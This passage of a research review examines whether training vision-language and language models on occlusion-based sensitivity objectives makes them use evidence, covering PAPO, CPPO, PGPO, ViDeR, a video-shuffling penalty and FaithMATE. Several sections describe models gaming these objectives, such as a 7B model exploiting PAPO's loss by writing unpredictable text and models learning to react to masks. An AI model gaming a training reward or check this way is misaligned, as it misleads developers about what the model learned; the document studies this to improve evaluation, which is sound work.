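Another of their results counts against masking augmentation. They painted over only the true distractor, which by definition carries no information, so a perfectly trained model's output shouldn't change. On Hard MNIST, the average change was 0.107 for the original classifier, 0.027 after DiET and 0.167 for a classifier trained on random masks. The classifier trained on random masks was also the worst on the X-rays. Its training probably included few images with one large, connected region missing. These classifiers were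 far from the ideal that Covert and colleagues describe.

Other methods use similar objectives. Saliency Guided Training, the procedure in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), came before DiET and hides the features with the smallest gradients. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a network to select a small set of features and keep its prediction when the others change. The others can take fixed values, plausible values or the most damaging values a search can find. The search gives the strongest guarantee about the selected features because it doesn't depend on one familiar set of replacement values.

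### Whether the explained model is still the original

After DiET, the new classifier chose the same label as the original on at least 99.5 percent of intact images in all three datasets. Bhalla and colleagues treat this as evidence that the new classifier is faithful to the original, but the two could still choose the same label for different reasons. If every review gives its star rating in both the headline and the last line, a classifier that uses only the headline will agree with one that uses only the last line on every real review. Neither of DiET's steps would penalise a switch from one to the other.

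The X-rays provide better evidence. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the noise patch to the pneumonia images, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 0, so it clearly relied on the patch. DiET's explanations highlighted the patch too. In the face photographs, the explanations highlighted wrinkles and bow ties as signs of grey hair, but agreement on labels can't establish whether the original classifier used them. DiET's explanations also generally beat gradient-based ones in removal tests on the original classifiers, which is somewhat reassuring.

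*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) compares masks made for one fixed classifier with masks made for a changing pool of classifiers that keep training on masked images, and states that the two "address fundamentally different notions of saliency". Masks made for the pool show what classifiers in general can use in an image. Someone investigating why a particular classifier made a mistake needs masks made for that classifier.

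Replacing a classifier's output with its average over many randomly masked copies of the input has a similar effect to retraining. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) analyse this technique in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. It makes explanations more stable, but it multiplies any effect that needs k visible features by the keep rate (the probability that a feature is left unmasked) to the power k. Combinations of features therefore count for less in the averaged classifier, and guarantees obtained by averaging apply only to that classifier, not to the original. To avoid this problem, Jin and colleagues sample masks to estimate how often the original classifier's prediction stays the same when more features are added to an explanation.

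An invariance objective can also change more than its developer intends. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) trains models to ignore spurious features and reports how sensitive they remain to both spurious and core features. These are the figures for ordinary training and for one of its methods, Cert-R4:

| Dataset | Spurious, ordinary | Spurious, Cert-R4 | Core, ordinary | Core, Cert-R4 |
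|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 497.44 | 0.93 | 332.3 | 39.4 |
| DecoyDERM | 6742.41 | 1.297 | 7918.7 | 453.7 |
| ISIC | 0.423 | 0.901 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Plant | 4011.40 | 89.38 | 4410.9 | 97.8 |

On DecoyMNIST and DecoyDERM, sensitivity to spurious features fell far more than sensitivity to core features, which is what the developer wants. On Plant, both fell by about 98 percent, so the model's relative sensitivity to the two hardly changed. A developer who measured only sensitivity to spurious features would have seen a large improvement on all three datasets.

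## Whether models learn to react to masks instead of using the evidence

Training with a sensitivity objective could make a model rely more on the evidence, or it could only teach the model to react to masks. Hsia and colleagues built the reaction to masks into their wrapper, so vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning are better evidence of what training alone does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

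Developers add sensitivity objectives to this training because vision-language models often seem to ignore the picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a picture contained a particular object, then painted the object black and asked again. Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes for 99 percent of the intact pictures and 94 percent of the painted ones. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered yes for 27 to 63 percent of the pictures.

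A model can keep its answer after masking and still be using the image, though. Black paint that follows an object's outline leaves its silhouette visible, and the rest of the scene may suggest that the object is there. Painting a rectangle over the object and the area right around it lowered the rate for Qwen3-VL-8B further, to 84 percent. Masking also weakened the models' preference for yes over no, even where the answer stayed the same. A reward for changing the answer could therefore penalize a sensible inference from context.

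### A reward for depending on the image

Wang and colleagues started by reading 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each question and makes the better ones more likely. In 67 percent of them, the model had misread the image, for example by attaching a label to the wrong side of a figure. GRPO rewards the final answer, with no separate reward for reading the image carefully.

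Their method, PAPO, adds one. It divides the image into small patches, blacks out each patch with a probability of 60 percent, and computes a ratio:

r = (probability of the response given the full image) ÷ (probability of the same response given the masked image)

The model doesn't write a new response to the masked image. PAPO only recalculates how likely the original response would have been. A ratio near 1 suggests that the model could have written the response from the question alone. PAPO therefore maximises the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a measure of how much they differ, which it estimates as:

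r − ln r − 1

The estimate is zero when r is 1 and has no upper limit. Suppose one word of a response has a probability of 0.9 with the full image and 0.3 with the masked one. Then r is 3 and the estimate is 0.90. Raising the 0.9 to 1 increases the estimate only to 1.13, while lowering the 0.3 to 0.03 increases it to 25.6. Both probabilities come from the model in training, so it can gain most of the available reward by changing how it responds to masked images. The loss rewards a lower probability on masked images equally whether the model has stopped guessing from the question, as the researchers want, or has learned to react to black patches.

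Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 4.4 to 17.5 percent across eight benchmarks. On tasks that depend more on the image, the gains were between 5.6 and 19.1 percent. The size of the gain depends a lot on the comparison, as these average accuracies show. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and the reference penalty keeps a model close to its starting version:

| Model size and ordinary training | Ordinary training (%) | PAPO (%) |
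|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| 3B, GRPO without the reference penalty | 50.18 | 53.15 |
| 7B, GRPO without the reference penalty | 61.30 | 61.47 |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.01 | 63.16 |
| 7B, DAPO with an entropy term | 62.27 | 63.16 |

PAPO's 17.5 percent gain was measured against a DAPO model whose training collapsed. An entropy term, which discourages the model from becoming too uncertain about its next word, delayed the collapse and reduced PAPO's advantage to less than one point. For the larger model, much of the gain therefore seems to come from more stable training.

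The fall in perception errors is better evidence that the model used the image more accurately. When the researchers classified errors by hand again, they found that PAPO had reduced perception errors by 30.5 percent. In a follow-up on 60 cases that GRPO had got wrong by misreading the image, PAPO corrected 41 percent, while 24 percent remained perception errors and 25 percent became errors of another kind. Classifying these errors doesn't involve masks, so a model couldn't reduce them by reacting to black patches.

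### How the perception loss fails

The model collapsed when the perception loss had too much weight, which Wang and colleagues call hacking. The 3B model averaged 49.92 percent at a weight of 0.02, the figure in the table, but only 34.38 percent at 0.04. The 7B model collapsed at 0.02 unless the researchers added more restraints. Two sizes are a small sample, but the result fits the argument that more flexible models can find unwanted solutions more easily.

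The collapsed 7B model put irrelevant words and numbers into its reasoning, even when the images were intact. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, and it rated the collapsed model's responses about 18 percent less related to the question than the GRPO model's. The divergence between the model's predictions for full and masked images also varied about 8.4 times as much from one token to the next. The researchers conclude that the model exploited the loss by writing unpredictable text. This is plausible because a small disturbance can change the next word's probability by a large factor when the model has no strong preference for that word, even if the disturbance removes no useful evidence.

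The collapsed model also gave worse ordinary answers, unlike the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built, which makes the problem easier to notice. A developer could still have missed it, because one 7B run that collapsed late in training averaged 59.35 percent, slightly more than GRPO, and scored 92.50 percent on counting objects, more than either stable run in the same comparison.

The most effective remedy combined an entropy term for the full image with one for the masked image. The researchers estimate entropy from the probability of the response's own tokens (their printed formula omits the necessary minus sign). Keeping the masked entropy low therefore also keeps the response fairly likely on the masked image, which directly limits how far the ratio can grow. The masked-image term only delayed the collapse when used alone, while the full-image term prevented it. This suggests that controlling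 the model's reaction to masks isn't enough if the model can also raise the divergence by writing worse text.

Blacking out the whole image worked less well than masking 60 to 80 percent of it, raising average accuracy by only 1.42 percent over GRPO and causing an earlier collapse. Wang and colleagues explain that a fully black image encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of its content. Any difference between having a picture and having none counts toward the loss, so the model doesn't need to distinguish one picture from another. The driving model that chose "stop" for every blank image and "slow" for nearly every real one would do well on this loss.

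Partial masks make it harder for a model to learn to react to the mask itself, because some of the picture is still visible and the missing part changes each time. They don't prevent it, since a model can recognise scattered black patches too. Wang and colleagues found that hiding the most noticeable objects first did worse than random masking. They suggest that this hides whole objects and teaches the model to attend to all of them indiscriminately.

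### Limiting what sensitivity can earn

CPPO, which Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, propose, limits the reward and compares the original image with two altered copies. One copy loses most of its content, either because black patches cover 80 percent of it or because a crop keeps only 30 percent. The other keeps its content but has slightly different colours or a mild rotation. Let a be the divergence between the model's outputs on the original and the mildly altered copy, and b the divergence between its outputs on the original and the copy with missing content. With the scaling factor set to 1, the loss for a token is:

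ln(1 + e^(a − b))

If a is 0.1, raising b from 3 to 6 lowers the loss only from 0.054 to 0.003. The incentive almost disappears once the model distinguishes the two copies, while PAPO's keeps growing. CPPO also applies the loss only to responses that score above their group's average, and only to the tokens whose uncertainty rises most when content is missing. This avoids rewarding a model for being sensitive to the image while it is making a mistake.

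The mildly altered copy discourages a model from reacting to just any change in the image, but the model could still satisfy the loss by recognising black patches or unusual crops. In smaller experiments on geometry problems, cropping alone gave an average accuracy of 38.5 percent, black patches alone gave 38.1, and both together gave 38.6. Since cropping adds no black patches, the benefit doesn't seem to depend on reacting to them, though the differences are small.

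On seven benchmarks, CPPO averaged 40.0 percent with the 3B model and 48.2 with the 7B model, while PAPO averaged 38.1 and 46.8. Ordinary GRPO reached 46.7 with the 7B model, so PAPO improved on it by only 0.1 percentage points in this comparison.

PGPO, the method in *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), measures how much the model's prediction for each token changes when the image is absent. It then gives tokens with a large change more of the credit or blame for the final answer. Before a last rescaling, a token with a relative score of 0.7 gets a weight of 2, and one with 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25. The final weights in a response always add up to the same total, so the model can increase its total reward only by answering correctly, not by becoming more sensitive to the image.

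This design seems safer. PGPO trained stably without an entropy term and averaged 54.70 percent with the 7B model, compared with 53.58 for PAPO and 52.69 for DAPO. The measured dependence on the image also rose during training. That rise is a little more informative than a rise in PAPO's loss would be, because PGPO doesn't reward dependence directly. But PGPO still uses this measure to distribute credit during training, so the rise isn't an independent check.

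### Hiding the regions a response attends to

The methods discussed so far either hide patches at random or remove the image. ViDeR, from *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), hides the regions that a particular response seems to use. It adapts a model to new questions without knowing the right answers. An existing approach to this samples many responses and rewards each according to how often its answer occurs among them. Two responses with the same answer therefore get the same reward, even if one describes a shop sign in the picture and the other guesses what shop is usually there.

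ViDeR samples 32 responses to a question and processes the first 16 in these steps:

1. It adds up the attention that the words of the reasoning pay to each part of the image.
2. It blacks out the 60 percent of the image that received the most attention.
3. It recalculates how likely each word of the same response is with those regions hidden.
4. It combines the drops in likelihood into a score S between 0 and 1, giving more weight to words that attended to the hidden regions.
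5. It multiplies the share of responses with that answer by (1 + S) to get the reward.

If half of the responses share an answer, a response with that answer earns 0.70 when S = 0.4 and 0.55 when S = 0.1. A less common answer can earn more than a more common one. For example, a response whose answer has a share of 0.4 earns 0.60 when S = 0.5, which is more than the 0.55 above.

ViDeR limits how much each word can contribute to its score. If a word was the model's top choice and its log-likelihood drops by d, it contributes d ÷ (1 + d). In the earlier example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 contributes 0.52, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.03 contributes 0.77. Going from the first fall to the second multiplied PAPO's estimate by 28. ViDeR also holds the model's weights fixed while it calculates the score, and training then makes well-rewarded responses more likely on the intact image. No gradient directly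 pushes down the probabilities on masked images, although they can still change because the model uses the same weights for masked and intact images.

Across eight benchmarks, ViDeR had the highest average accuracy for each of six small models, by 0.5 to 3.6 points over the next-best method in the main comparison. Zhang and colleagues then changed only how they altered the image:

| Reward | Qwen3.5-0.8B, average (%) | InternVL3-1B, average (%) |
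|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 63.09 | 47.87 |
| Answer frequency only | 64.25 | 58.97 |
| With Gaussian noise over the image | 63.47 | 60.73 |
| With the whole image black | 64.38 | 61.45 |
| With random regions black | 65.06 | 61.07 |
| With the attended regions black | 65.88 | 62.63 |

Hiding the attended regions beat hiding the whole image by 1.5 points on one model and 1.2 on the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that whole-image occlusion tests only whether a response depends on having an image, while local occlusion tests whether it depends on particular evidence. Hiding the attended regions also beat hiding random regions of the same total size, which supports their argument because both methods leave 40 percent of the image visible.

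However, much of the gain on InternVL3-1B doesn't depend on hiding the right evidence. Even noise, which the researchers think may change probabilities for unrelated reasons, scored 1.8 points higher than answer frequency, about half of ViDeR's 3.7-point gain. This may be because answer frequency gives every response the same reward when they all agree, so the model can't learn from them. Any score that gives the responses different rewards avoids this problem.

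Most surprisingly, rewarding S (sensitivity to masks) alone, with no regard for which answer was common, raised InternVL3-1B's ordinary accuracy to 60.92 percent. The reward included no signal about correctness. This is good evidence that such a reward doesn't have to produce gaming. But each run made only ten updates, using 20 questions twice in batches of four. That gives a model little time to discover an unwanted solution, and PAPO's collapses came from much longer training.

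Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a response can depend on a region even when the model misreads it. In one of their examples, the model recognises the film poster but names the character when asked for the actor.

### A penalty for unchanged answers

The clearest evidence on what added sensitivity consists of comes from a video study that shuffled frames instead of hiding them. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about the order of events. A model that follows the video should often change its answer when the frames are shuffled. With ordinary rewards, the share of unchanged answers on new questions rose abruptly from about 0.75 to 0.91, mostly between training steps 16 and 24. The same rise occurred in a second run with a different random seed.

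Xu then added a penalty for answers that were both correct and unchanged after shuffling. Penalties of 0, 1 and 2 gave these results:

| | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged answers | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correct and unchanged | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

This is a trained check because the penalty and the test use the same shuffling, although the test questions are new. Between the first and last columns, accuracy fell by 0.27 and the share of unchanged answers fell by 0.43. Xu takes the difference to mean that the penalty removed accuracy that came from the shortcut and left "a substantial vision-grounded core".

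The published rates allow a closer look. All three come from the same 640 questions and are averages over the later checkpoints of each run, so subtracting them gives the remaining combinations. With no penalty, for example, 0.82 of answers were correct and 0.78 were correct and unchanged, so 0.04 were correct and changed. The full breakdown is:

| | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
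| Correct, unchanged | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Correct, changed | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Wrong, unchanged | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, changed | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Changed answers rose from 0.09 to 0.52 of the total, an increase of 0.43. Of that increase, 0.13 came from questions the model answered correctly on the original video and 0.30 from questions it answered wrongly. About 70 percent of the added sensitivity therefore fell on wrong answers. (Rounding could move the 0.30 by up to 0.03.)

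This doesn't fit Xu's reading well. The study's own test treats a correct answer as depending on the order of events if the answer changes, and such answers made up only 0.17 of all answers under the strongest penalty. Most of the remaining accuracy came from answers that still didn't change. The training had some of the intended effect, since 0.17 is about four times the original figure, but a developer who saw only the fall from 0.91 to 0.48 would greatly overestimate that effect.

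The reward itself may explain the wrong answers. In the right format, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.1. Under a penalty of 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0, less than a wrong answer. Under a penalty of 2 it earns −1, so answering correctly earns more on average only if shuffling changes the answer more than 55 percent of the time. For any question the model can answer from a single frame, a wrong answer therefore earns more than a correct one. Xu could test this explanation by reporting accuracy on the shuffled videos. If the model often answers correctly on those and wrongly on the originals, it has learned to avoid the penalty by answering the originals wrongly.

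The unchanged answers are also ambiguous, as they were when Lan and colleagues masked objects. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model can use the picture in each frame and still give the same answer. The study measures whether the model depends on frame order, which is a narrower question than whether it uses the video.

The timing of the penalty mattered too. Xu applied a penalty of 1 for 50 steps, starting at different points in the ordinary run. Starting before the abrupt rise brought unchanged answers down to 0.60, but starting after it left them between 0.78 and 0.88. Nanda's argument about the easiest solution to learn would predict this for a model that already answers well without following the order. Xu notes that the result is for one model and one form of penalty.

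### Tasks that cannot be solved without looking

Another way to make a model use the image is to train it on questions it can't answer without the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first showed that ordinary training data rarely requires this. They trained a 3B model on geometry problems with every picture replaced by a plain grey canvas. When tested with the real pictures, it had improved 52 percent as much as it did when trained with them, and a 7B model had improved 78 percent as much.

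These results also show how a blank-image test can mislead someone comparing a model before and after training. The original 3B model's accuracy was 0.175 with real pictures and 0.090 with grey ones, a gap of 0.085. After training on grey canvases, its accuracy was 0.300 with real pictures and 0.104 with grey ones, a gap of 0.196. The model's apparent reliance on images more than doubled, although it never saw a useful image in training. The test correctly shows that the trained model needs the picture to answer, but training had probably improved its reasoning about what it could already see. A larger drop in accuracy under occlusion is therefore weak evidence that training taught a model to look at images.

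The researchers built a set of problems to meet two conditions. The first, visual necessity, means the image raises the chance of a correct answer. They measured it for each question by subtracting the model's success rate over 16 attempts without the image from its success rate over 16 attempts with the image. The second, learnability, means the untrained model gets some attempts right and some wrong, so the reward can favour the right ones. Of the new problems, 92.9 percent met both conditions, and the model answered correctly without the image only 0.3 percent of the time.

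Each problem shows labelled points on a plot and asks a question such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" A second version of the plot changes one fact. In one pair, the lowest point moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6 while the question stays the same. Other pairs change something that doesn't affect the answer. A model that ignores the plot gives the same answer to both versions, so it can't get both right when the correct answers differ.

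Training used an ordinary reward for correct answers in the right format, with no masks and no bonus for sensitivity. After 100 steps, the 7B model's accuracy at finding and reading the right point rose from 0.425 to 0.875 on plots with 20 points, which was more points than any training plot had. With a grey image at test time, accuracy was zero. In each of four runs, training on grey images instead gave essentially none of the improvement after 30 steps. The model therefore needed the pictures both to learn the skill and to use it.

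When the researchers put a caption containing the needed information next to each training image, the model still earned nearly all of the reward, but its accuracy from the image alone rose by only 0.120 after 30 steps, compared with 0.323 without captions. The images were the same, so including them in the prompt wasn't enough to produce the larger gain. Models apparently learn to use images when the reward requires it.

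This matters for PAPO, CPPO and PGPO, whose main experiments all trained on the ViRL39K dataset. Ye, Jiang and colleagues found that without images, one model kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended ViRL39K questions, and another kept about half. Training on ViRL39K alone barely changed accuracy on the 20-point plots (−0.010), but accuracy rose by 0.275 when a third of the training problems were plots. A sensitivity objective may partly compensate for questions that don't need the image. If so, replacing some of those questions with plot problems would be safer, because a model can't answer plot problems correctly by reacting to a mask.

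The approach is harder to apply to photographs, where nobody can guarantee that an answer requires looking at the image. Training only on plots also reduced accuracy on other ViRL39K questions from 0.509 to 0.419, although the one-third mixture avoided this loss. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly by training PAPO on the plots.

### What the researchers tested afterward

None of the six training studies computed occlusion attributions on the trained model and tested whether they identified the evidence it used. Apart from accuracy, these were their closest checks:

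| Study | Check related to image use |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (PAPO) | Attention maps, noise images, and divergence under random masks on a collapsed model |
| Rezaei and colleagues (CPPO) | Effect of each image alteration on accuracy, using the original model only |
| Ye, Li and colleagues (PGPO) | Change in the method's own image-dependence score during training |
| Zhang and colleagues (ViDeR) | Examples of written reasoning |
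| Xu (video penalty) | Unchanged answers under the same shuffling as in training |
| Ye, Jiang and colleagues (plots) | Grey images, and pairs of plots that differ in one fact |

PAPO could teach a model to depend on any picture it is given. Wang and colleagues put pictures of random noise next to text-only questions, where such a model should do worse. With the 3B model, PAPO scored 40.74 percent, against 39.34 for GRPO; with the 7B model, it scored 50.55, against 50.76. These scores are a reasonable sign that PAPO didn't cause this dependence, but they don't show how the models react to black patches.

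The pairs of plots are the strongest check in the table because both versions are ordinary plots with no filler, so reacting to masks can't help the model. On an older set of such pairs that the researchers never used for training, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 0.768 to 0.948.

The same plots could be used for the missing test of occlusion attributions. A tester knows which point determines the answer and can paint plain background over it, which leaves another ordinary plot with a known correct answer. Covering the point with a black square would hide the same evidence but make the mask obvious. If PAPO training greatly increased the model's reaction to the black square but hardly changed its reaction to the plain background, the model would have learned to react to the mask.

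## Whether gains on a trained check carry over to other checks

A developer who has trained a model on one check can test it with a second check meant to measure the same property. Both scores should rise if training improved that property, but the second score should stay about the same if the model only learned to do well on the first check. The video penalty study couldn't show which happened because it used the same shuffling in training and testing.

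### What a second check can establish

The change in each score has two parts:

rise in trained score = real improvement + change in the trained check's error

rise in held-out score = real improvement + change in the held-out check's error

Training favours any change in the trained check's error that raises the score. A held-out check is informative only if its own error doesn't change in the same way. In the film review example, one altered output reversed all four standard scores, so a developer who trained on comprehensiveness and then ran a deletion test would learn almost nothing new. Using a different filler helps, but a model that has learned to react to any strange text may react to mask tokens, rows of dots and broken-off sentences alike.

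A held-out score may also stay flat because it measures something different from the trained check, in which case the flat score isn't evidence of gaming.

One way to find flaws that the checks share is to run them on cases where the right explanation is known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit a model's knowledge to establish which of two explanations is faithful, then count how often a metric scores that explanation higher. Planting a feature in the training data serves the same purpose.

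### FaithMATE

The most thorough transfer experiment concerns language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Here the tester hides the model's own reasoning instead of part of the question. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, present a framework called FaithMATE, which has four steps:

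1. The model writes 40 different pieces of reasoning for each question.
2. One faithfulness metric ranks them.
3. The researchers train the model either to imitate the top-ranked reasoning (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer it to the bottom-ranked reasoning (direct preference optimization, or DPO).
4. They measure the trained model on all six metrics.

They did this with Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic puzzles).

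Two of the metrics are occlusion checks. Truncation, which the researchers call early answering, cuts off a third of the reasoning, and the filler test replaces all of it with dots. Each score is the resulting fall in the model's confidence in its original answer. A third metric swaps a word in the reasoning for its opposite, which should also lower confidence. A fourth paraphrases the reasoning, and confidence should stay the same. The fifth, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to test whether the same words in the question matter for the reasoning and for the answer. It takes five minutes per question, so the researchers used it only for evaluation.

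The sixth metric is the most independent. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which trains a model to forget the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, with a penalty that keeps its other predictions close to the original. If the answer then changes, the model probably relied on that knowledge. Tutek and colleagues found that unlearning removed the targeted information and left other abilities largely intact. Sun and colleagues' score is the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. The test never gives the model damaged text, so a learned reaction to dots or missing sentences can't raise the score directly.

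Unlearning measures a different kind of reliance from the occlusion checks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) formally defines the unlearning test as comparing the model's answers without written reasoning before and after unlearning. The test uses only questions that the model, before unlearning, answers the same way with and without reasoning. On such questions, the filler test should usually find little reliance on the written text. Unlearning and an occlusion check therefore seem less likely to share a flaw than two occlusion checks, but disagreement between them would be harder to interpret.

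### How far the gains carried over

Each model, dataset and training method gives one case, so there are 12 cases for every metric used in training. The table shows how many of the 12 had a higher score afterward:

| Trained on | Truncation | Filler | Mistake | Paraphrase | CC-SHAP | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Filler | 10 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
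| Mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Training on one of the four perturbation metrics raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. It raised the other perturbation metrics in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If training moved these scores at random, about half would rise. The cases aren't independent, since each trained model supplies several, but 40 of 48 is well above half. The OpenBookQA result of 45 of 72 is much weaker evidence that gains carry over.

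The gains were small. On OpenBookQA, the average unlearning score was 0.19 before training. Training on the filler test raised it by 0.040, truncation by 0.033, paraphrase by 0.021 and inserted mistakes by 0.010, compared with 0.048 for training on unlearning itself. On LogiQA, the filler test again transferred best, with a gain of 0.026, while truncation gained 0.008.

There were also some real losses that the averages don't show. Five of the eight failures to raise the unlearning score were with Gemma on LogiQA. In the worst of these, DPO on truncation lowered the score by 0.066 (95 percent confidence interval for the change, −0.090 to −0.035).

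These results are evidence against pure gaming, because learning only to exploit the filler test should not make a model rely more on the knowledge behind its reasoning steps. On OpenBookQA, training on truncation, paraphrase or unlearning raised the filler score by about 0.020, slightly more than the 0.018 from training on the filler test itself, so much of the gain seems to come from something these targets have in common.

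That common factor may be general improvement in the model rather than faithfulness. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by an average of 7.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 with DPO, and a generally better model might score higher on several metrics. Training on randomly ranked reasoning would show how much of the transfer comes from extra training alone. On LogiQA, scores still transferred even though accuracy hardly changed on average, so better accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

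When Sun and colleagues read the examples with the largest gains, they found that gains shared by several metrics often came from reasoning that fitted the final answer better, whether or not the answer was right. For example, when asked which wheel would stop a car quicker, one model originally reasoned that dry brake pads give the most friction, then chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet pads but argued that water acts as a bonding agent, and its truncation score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning supports the answer, which is part of what faithfulness requires, but a reader could easily mistake the higher score for better reasoning.

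Transfer is uneven across the table, which is a good reason not to treat any one metric as a measure of faithfulness in general. Some of the successful transfers are also less informative because they are between similar checks. On LogiQA, the original models scored almost the same on truncation and filler (0.707 and 0.705 for Llama), so these two checks are nearly duplicates there. Transfer between them succeeded in 20 of 24 cases (83 percent) across both datasets, compared with 76 of 120 (63 percent) for the other perturbation pairs.

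Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the more reliable training target because its gains carried over to the other metrics more consistently. They count 47 successes in 55 cases, after leaving out supervised fine-tuning of Llama on LogiQA because its results were exceptionally poor. The table above includes that run, which brings the count to 48 of 60, or 80 percent. This is slightly below the 83 percent for transfer in the other direction, so these counts give the recommendation little support.

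Both of FaithMATE's training methods train only on intact questions and reasoning, and use the damaged versions only to rank the reasoning. No gradient directly lowers the model's confidence on damaged text, whereas PAPO's loss does this for masked images. FaithMATE shows that selecting explanations with an occlusion check can bring wider benefits, but it is much weaker evidence that these benefits hold under sensitivity objectives such as PAPO's, where the training loss can change the masked outputs.

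### When sensitivity and invariance conflict

Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA. A model scores well on the mistake metric if it changes its answer when the reasoning changes, and on the paraphrase metric if it keeps its answer when only the wording changes. A model that follows the meaning of its reasoning would do well on both, but one that reacts more strongly to any change in the text would improve on the mistake metric and get worse on the paraphrase metric.

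Merging models provided further evidence of this. Sun and colleagues combined, in pairs, the weight changes from versions of Llama trained on different metrics. Merging the truncation and filler versions raised the truncation score on OpenBookQA from 0.12 in the original model to 0.38, and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38. All six merged models scored much higher than the original on truncation, filler and inserted mistakes. All six also did worse on paraphrase, even the three that included the paraphrase-trained version, and a developer who looked only at the three sensitivity metrics would have missed this decline.

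On LogiQA, training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in only two of six cases, so the conflict between the two checks isn't inevitable. It also seems to be mostly one-way, since training on paraphrase raised the truncation score in 10 of 12 cases and the filler score in 9. Sun and colleagues suggest that ignoring harmless changes is the more basic ability and supports sensitivity to harmful ones. The counts fit this idea, but two datasets are too few to establish it.

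Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, found a similar conflict without changing the training. Their method has the model write its reasoning as usual, then stops it from attending to some or all of the question while it produces the final answer. They varied the hidden share of the question on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions:

| Check | Nothing hidden | 80 percent hidden | All hidden | Better |
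|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.326 | 0.930 | 0.950 | higher |
| Truncation | 0.222 | 0.679 | 0.739 | higher |
| Answer changes when other reasoning replaces the original | 0.992 | 0.834 | 0.746 | higher |
| Answer changes when only the question changes | 0.226 | 0.480 | 0.650 | lower |

The filler score rose largely because of the design. If the model can't attend to the question and dots have replaced its reasoning, it has almost nothing left to answer from. The two swap tests suggest that its answers followed the reasoning less closely. Wang, Yao and colleagues combine the four results into a geometric mean, which rose from 0.486 to 0.723 at 80 percent, the setting they chose for their main experiments. A geometric mean can rise even when half of its components get worse.

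A sensitivity gain is therefore more convincing if the model also stays stable under harmless changes. CPPO uses the mildly altered copy of each image as such a control during training.

### New questions are not a new check

A check used in training still counts as a trained check when the tester runs it on new data. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between testing on new data and testing with a new method.

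In one study, Llama models answered multiple-choice questions and then explained their answers. The study measured how much each word of the question mattered to the answer and to the explanation, and scored the explanation by how well the two rankings of words agreed. It then used DPO to train the model to prefer the best of five explanations to the worst. One version computed the word scores with LIME, which masks words at random, and the other used integrated gradients.

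With LIME, the average rank correlation for the 8B model on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, rose from 0.182 to 0.206. The gain carried over to CODAH, a dataset the model hadn't trained on, where the correlation rose from 0.195 to 0.216. But the gains did not carry over to other attribution methods. Training with integrated gradients on ECQA left the LIME correlation there at 0.177 for the 8B model and changed it from 0.194 to 0.192 for the 3B model.

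Admoni and colleagues argue that this isn't gaming, because cosine similarity, which they hadn't optimised, rose too, by up to 92.8 percent. That argument is weak because they computed cosine similarity from the same LIME scores as the rank correlation, so a model that exploited a flaw in LIME could raise both. The 92.8 percent increase was also small in absolute terms, from about 0.011 to 0.021 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

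Their other explanation, that the attribution methods measure different things, is more plausible. LIME and integrated gradients chose the same best explanation out of five about 20 percent of the time. Random choices would agree equally often, though the researchers call this moderate agreement. The two methods apparently shared almost nothing that training could improve, so we can't infer from the lack of transfer whether the model gamed LIME.

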